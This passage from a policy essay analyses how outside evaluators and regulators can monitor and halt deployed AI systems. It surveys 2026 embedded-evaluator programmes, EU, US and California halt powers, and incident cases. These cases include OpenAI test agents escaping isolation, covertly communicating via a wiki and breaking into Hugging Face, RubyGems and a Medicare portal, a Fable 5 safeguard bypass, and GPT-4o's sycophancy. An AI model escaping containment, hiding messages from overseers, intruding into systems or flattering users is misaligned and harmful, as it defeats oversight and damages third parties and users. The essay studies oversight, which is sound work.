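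Real arrangements often mix levels of access. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) worked through an interface but had more access than a customer would. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

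Access to internal evidence has grown since 2025. For its review of an Anthropic risk report that year, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave access to its most capable internal models. In a May 2026 review, METR noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations and a staff survey. METR had received some of that evidence through other collaborations. A monitor that depends on such arrangements may lose access when a collaboration ends.

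Outsiders have found faults in AI companies' monitoring that the companies had missed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with a similar result. These exercises tested the companies' monitoring, so they don't show how quickly an outsider would notice a change in a system's behaviour. But a developer with flawed monitoring may also miss such a change, so the lack of a report from the developer is weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

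### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Two months later, the companies had carried out their pledges to very different degrees.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the reported terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted text.

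Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest and has more freedom than the others. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of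 OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, and its findings are meant primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

These terms let assessors see much less than an employee can. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships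 with assessors over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four projects but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge, partly because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The published terms support that conclusion. Anthropic has come much closer to what Altman pledged, though so far with only one evaluator.

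Neither Anthropic's programme nor OpenAI's gives a monitor what it would need to decide when to halt a deployed system. Anthropic doesn't let even METR see customer data, so the evaluators can't read real users' requests. Blackwell's test ranks neither their access nor a log feed above the other, because each can reveal things the other can't. Most of OpenAI's projects concern training and internal use, so they may find faults before release but won't show how the public uses a model afterwards.

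The projects are also short. If the prescription agent has a 1% chance of shifting each day, a six-week assessment starting on release day has about a two-in-three chance of ending before the shift, and a four-month assessment has about a three-in-ten chance. Publishing findings only at the end of a project adds further delay. An agreement meant to support halts should last as long as the system is in use and require evaluators to tell the monitor immediately about any sign of a harmful shift.

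### Objections to deep access

Security is a serious objection, because every additional person or computer with access gives attackers another target. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and, in a later incident, probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Both companies' programmes make deep access safer by having evaluators work on site, and Anthropic also supplies the hardware. But a regulator that only needs to detect a shift can avoid much of the risk by leaving the weights with the developer.

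Trade secrets are hard to separate from safety evidence. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, says that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly for fear that the evaluators' staff would take secrets to rivals. The companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions, and OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over whole reports.

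A monitor with the power to halt a system, such as a regulator, can avoid some disputes over publication because it can act on the evidence before lawyers agree on what to publish. The evaluator could send the regulator the full findings in confidence and publish a redacted version later. Outsiders would still need the public report to judge whether the regulator acted reasonably.

Evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise a company that chooses and pays them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with the company, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's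 conditions for independence bar evaluators from holding its shares.

Pressure on employees can also weaken a monitor's access. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator, which would make private interviews less useful.

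A compromised evaluator can still be useful if its bias is mild. Suppose it sees the logs but suppresses half of all flags at random, and the regulator knows this. The flag probabilities fall to 0.025 before the shift and 0.30 after it, and the first-order delay rises from 5 days to about 11, still far below 42 days. But an evaluator that decides once to protect the company may suppress every flag, and then its clean reports would give the regulator no information. The regulator should therefore choose the evaluator, pay it from a levy on developers, and keep its own outside check.

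The last objection is that a small team can't keep up with a large company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. The inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident supports his view. Three researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident.

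A monitor with a narrower question needs fewer people. The regulator of the prescription agent only has to find out whether unsafe approvals have become more common, not understand the whole company. Even so, if a filter marks 1% of 20,000 daily requests for review and each takes a pharmacist five minutes, the regulator needs about 17 hours of pharmacists' time a day. If it doesn't have enough pharmacists for that, it can read the logs from one day in three, choosing the days at random and keeping the choice secret from the developer. By the same first-order formula, this raises the delay from 5 days to about 15 and the penalty needed to deter concealment from 52 to about 155.

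## Powers to halt and what recorded cases show

A regulator that has read the logs and concluded that an agent's behaviour has changed still needs the legal power to stop it. We have so far assumed that the prescription regulator has that power, but most real monitors don't. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

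### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it. Under *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, it may then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine.

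Under Article 93, the evidence the Commission needs depends on the measure it requests. It can request steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. A recall, the strongest measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate". That test is vaguer, but a court would presumably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a milder request.

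The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission's evaluators may get the same depth of access as the provider's own employees, including access to the weights and the servers that host the model. The Commission may also make the provider switch off any logging that would track this access, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise the tests and treat them differently. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

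The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health or safety. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must first find, on an initial look at the evidence (*prima facie*), that the provider has infringed the Act.

That finding depends on the provider's conduct rather than the system's behaviour, which is what a stopping rule addresses. A developer that assessed its risks properly, monitored its model and reported a problem at once might have broken no rule when the model began to do harm. The Commission could then be 90% sure that the model's behaviour had shifted but far less sure of an infringement, and it would have to use the slower route.

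A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. For a request under Article 93, the procedural rights in an older product safety regulation apply where needed, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by Springlex, an online copy of EU law. That regulation gives a company at least ten working days, or about two weeks, to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority may act first but must then hear the company as soon as possible. By the prescription regulator's figures, two weeks of undetected or unpunished harm cause a loss of 140, compared with 100 for wrongly shutting the agent down for good.

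The Commission's AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any request. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. Article 93 sets no time limit for the dialogue, so a developer could delay a halt by prolonging it, much as it could with promised tests.

Article 93 also sets no end date for a restriction and no test for lifting it. The procedural rules are clearer about cases that end without a fine, which the Commission can reopen if the provider breaks its commitments, if its information was misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Passing an evaluation in March therefore does not protect a developer if its model shifts in June.

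The Commission has used these powers cautiously. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, but the Commission told Bloomberg it had sent the two companies only information requests (Newsit, *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*).

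### The American directive

The United States halted a model before the EU's powers took effect, and did so without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from reaching other countries.

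As Perez notes, the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so an outsider can't tell what evidence such an order requires. An executive order on AI from earlier that month doesn't say who may halt a deployment. Anthropic also had no real chance to reply in advance, since it had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, again without publishing a standard that the models had to meet.

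Governments can also obtain a delay without the power to order one. According to Perez, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-5.6 in the same month, under protest, because the government asked it to. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements.

### California's proposal

On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their own models. None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

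According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarises the report behind the announcement, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control before issuing an order. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

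| | European Commission | US directive of June 2026 | California proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Serious concern after an evaluation, or a first-look finding of infringement for urgent measures | No published standard | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control |
| Developer's reply | Normally before the measure, afterwards if urgent | None of substance before the order | In court, after the order takes effect |
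| How the order ends | No rule in Article 93 | The government lifted it after talks and new safeguards | Officials lift it once the imminent danger has passed |

California's proposal comes closest to a complete rule, but it demands "compelling" evidence. If that means a posterior of 90%, the prescription regulator would need four flags in a row after a long run of clean checks, when one is otherwise enough for it to shut the agent down. The agent would also have to threaten a catastrophe, and forty unsafe approvals would fall far short of one. Current state law defines a catastrophe as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage.

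CalMatters adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. If officials have to ask first, a company could gain several days by agreeing and taking some modest step. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the related objection that words such as "emergency" call for judgment and specify no measurement. It makes the same objection to the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal that three members of Congress outlined on 19 November.

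According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic proposed in October that independent evaluators report risks to California's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model. The court could also stop the model's internal use or further development. OpenAI's recommendations supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders against risky models.

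The order of these steps determines which error the public risks while the judge decides. Suppose a hearing on the prescription agent takes five days and always reaches the right answer. If the agent keeps running, the expected harm is about 50 × p, where p is the posterior. If the regulator stops it first, the expected loss is 17 × (1 − p), because stopping a sound agent loses five days of service plus the 12 spent switching the pharmacies to manual approval and back. Stopping first is better once the posterior exceeds roughly 25%. Anthropic's procedure would therefore suit weak evidence, and California's would suit strong evidence or a danger that could become irreversible within days.

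### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The directive of June 2026 is the clearest recorded case of a government stopping a deployed frontier model. The dates come mostly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.
- **12 June:** The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and it issued the directive. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
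- **26 June:** The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the export controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

An order to restrict a system can become a full halt if the developer cannot apply the restriction. The government had barred one group of users, but Americans lost access too. A regulator that plans to order partial measures should first check that the developer can carry them out.

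The dispute was about what the Amazon report proved. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the exploit had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, because a much weaker model would have produced it too.

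The government pointed to the bypass but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Its concern may still have been reasonable. A bypass is evidence about how well the safeguards work, even if it has released only harmless material, and these safeguards restricted a model that Anthropic itself describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic replies that the reported bypass worked only on requests that its filters block as a precaution, and that nobody had found a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. The company also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the government has published too little for an outsider to judge who is right.

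No behavioural shift took place in this case. If the weakness was real, Fable 5 had it on the day of release, so the government discovered it late and had no change time to estimate. The case is still useful for estimating the loss from a possible false halt. Users went without Fable 5 for 19 days. Using the prescription regulator's figures, a false pause of that length would lose 31 (19 for the service and 12 for the changeover), compared with 100 for a false shutdown. But nobody knew on 12 June that the halt would last 19 days. The order had no end date and no restart rule, so it could have become permanent, and anyone weighing it that day had to count part of the loss from a false shutdown.

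The halt also led Anthropic to train a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests than before. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, users are still having harmless requests blocked because of a false alarm.

The government may have been right even though no harm occurred. In the earlier example, a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of disaster was enough to justify a halt, even with no flags. The stronger criticism is that the government acted on a standard that outsiders couldn't check. Anthropic accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law.

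Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much capability a bypass adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A government could use such a scale to announce in advance which findings would trigger a halt. The government should set that trigger itself, because the companies drafting the scale would be subject to the trigger.

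### Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, bears on the assumption that the developer sees trouble first. The agents involved were not deployed. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards when about 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from each other, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet.

- **9 to 13 July 2026:** About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start to 9 July, while other accounts place the attack on 11 to 13 July, perhaps because they leave out the escape from the test environment.
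- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them. It told the public the next day.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a technical report, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

Hugging Face, the victim, was therefore the first to know about the attack and to act. It could close its own systems to the agents but couldn't switch them off. OpenAI could have switched them off, but for at least a week after the attack began it didn't know that they were responsible. Perez makes the general point that stopping an agentic system in one place may leave it running elsewhere.

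Before 20 July, OpenAI hadn't yet traced the attack to its agents, so its silence was not evidence that they were behaving well, however honest the company was.

Researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had attacked another service, the shared software library RubyGems, in May. If OpenAI's staff recognised that attack at the time, the company had two months before the July attack to improve the controls on its tests and warn others. If they didn't, its monitoring failed, and a stricter duty to report what staff know would not have helped.

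After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs, according to Hardwareluxx, and identified three in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems through weak passwords or pages that required no password. That is about one run in 47,000, so these cases were unlikely to be found without searching the developer's records.

It is also unclear whether EU law covers such tests. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree that an escape brings a model under the rules. If they are right, the Commission could act on an agent's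 behaviour only after release, even if the agent had already broken into a European company.

### The Medicare portal and the Graz wiki

An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the access was reported on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 of those 84 days to find out about the access, depending on which day in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 days passed before the report. Most of the delay came before OpenAI found out. A law that sets a reporting deadline from the day a developer discovers an incident can shorten only the delay after discovery. Searching the logs every week would have shortened the delay before it, provided that the search could recognise the access.

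A case involving a wiki in Graz, Austria, is an example of the second kind of delay. On 5 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used the wiki as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Cornelißen cites a report by The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the public confirmation. The Commission's spokesman wouldn't say when the incident report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI informed the regulator much earlier than it informed the public.

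Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the Commission had received incident reports from companies but still lacked an overall view. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

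Her account suggests that a monitor shouldn't rely only on the developer for information. The victim or outside researchers were the first to publicly report the Hugging Face and RubyGems attacks. A regulator of AI agents should therefore give companies that agents might attack an easy way to report suspicious intrusions, even when they can't tell whose agent was responsible.

### An update that users noticed

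In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. The change occurred in a deployed system, and its timing was known almost to the hour.

OpenAI rolled the update out on 24 and 25 April, and users soon posted examples of the flattery online. OpenAI responded without an order from any outside monitor. On the evening of 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

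OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that before release the new version did well on standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The developer thus had a warning that outsiders lacked, but it consisted of a few people's impressions and conflicted with the formal measurements.

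This case supports using outside checks to catch common changes in behaviour. The flattery appeared in so many ordinary conversations that users noticed it without access to logs. A regulator with a good set of test conversations could probably have detected it within a day if it had thought to measure flattery. A rare fault would not have drawn so many complaints.

OpenAI also had a fallback in the old version, so acting on early complaints cost users very little.

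### Cruise

California's suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise is an older case and concerns cars, but the regulator had a clear power to halt and the developer controlled the evidence. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

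Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended with the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV asked for the full footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped running its driverless cars across the country two days later.

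Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, gave a milder account of the meeting. It found that Cruise's staff tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's staff already knew about it. Whether they meant to mislead officials or only hoped the video would show the dragging, the regulator left the meeting without learning this most important fact.

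In Milgrom's theory, a sceptical regulator would have assumed the worst about anything Cruise left out. The DMV instead seems to have accepted the first account until another agency contradicted it. The omission then came to light within days because others had already seen the evidence. A fault recorded only in a developer's logs might have stayed hidden for months.

The fines came to about $2 million, far less than the loss of the business. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, though high costs and competition also contributed. In the reporting condition, F was therefore mostly the loss of permits and trust. A regulator that can withdraw a permit for incomplete disclosure can deter a company more than its fines alone would. This only works on companies that need the permit, and AI developers don't need one to offer a chatbot in California.

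The suspension had no end date. The DMV told Cruise what steps it had to take before applying for reinstatement, which left the burden of proof with the company. This is close to the restart rule recommended earlier for a paused agent.

### The cases nobody recorded

None of these cases exactly matches the situation the stopping rule addresses, in which an outside monitor halts a deployed AI model after a change that only its developer could see. Fable 5 didn't change, the Hugging Face agents weren't deployed, and GPT-4o's users could see the change. The Cruise case comes closest, but the car probably had the fault before the accident exposed it. There may be no exact match because hidden changes are rare, or because developers never disclosed them.

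Even if every entry is accurate, the record can overstate the share of harmful shifts that users can see. Suppose 100 harmful shifts occur. Users can see 20 of them, and the other 80 appear only in developers' logs. If developers notice half of those 80 and disclose half of what they notice, 20 become known. The record would then contain 40 shifts, half of them visible to users, although users could see only a fifth of all 100. A regulator that relied on the record would put too much trust in complaints and public tests.

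Recorded delays understate the true ones for a similar reason, because the 2026 incidents with the longest delays are probably still unknown. A list compiled on 1 September 2026 would have missed the RubyGems attack, the Graz wiki and the Medicare portal, which all became public within the next eleven days.

Perez examined a larger sample of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different companies classified them independently, under rules fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. When a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly legal authority in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly technical capacity in cases involving physical harm or agents. This is better evidence than a handful of famous cases, but it also omits harms that nobody reported. The 80% is not the share of cases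 in which someone should have stopped the system, since some of those harms were over before anyone could have intervened and others may have been too small to justify a halt.

Famous cases also leave out the monitors that waited and were right. If a regulator sees two flags, keeps an agent running and later learns that it was sound, no journalist writes about it. A record made up of disasters makes early halts look better than they are, while a record of controversial halts such as Fable 5 makes them look worse.

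Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies. Anthropic's July review found three incidents partly because it covered 140,000 runs, and a rival that searched none would have fewer incidents on record. The review is still unusually useful because Anthropic reported both how many runs it searched and how many had gone wrong. A monitor needs both numbers for deployed systems to estimate a hazard rate. It could get them by requiring developers to report every search of their logs, including those that found nothing.
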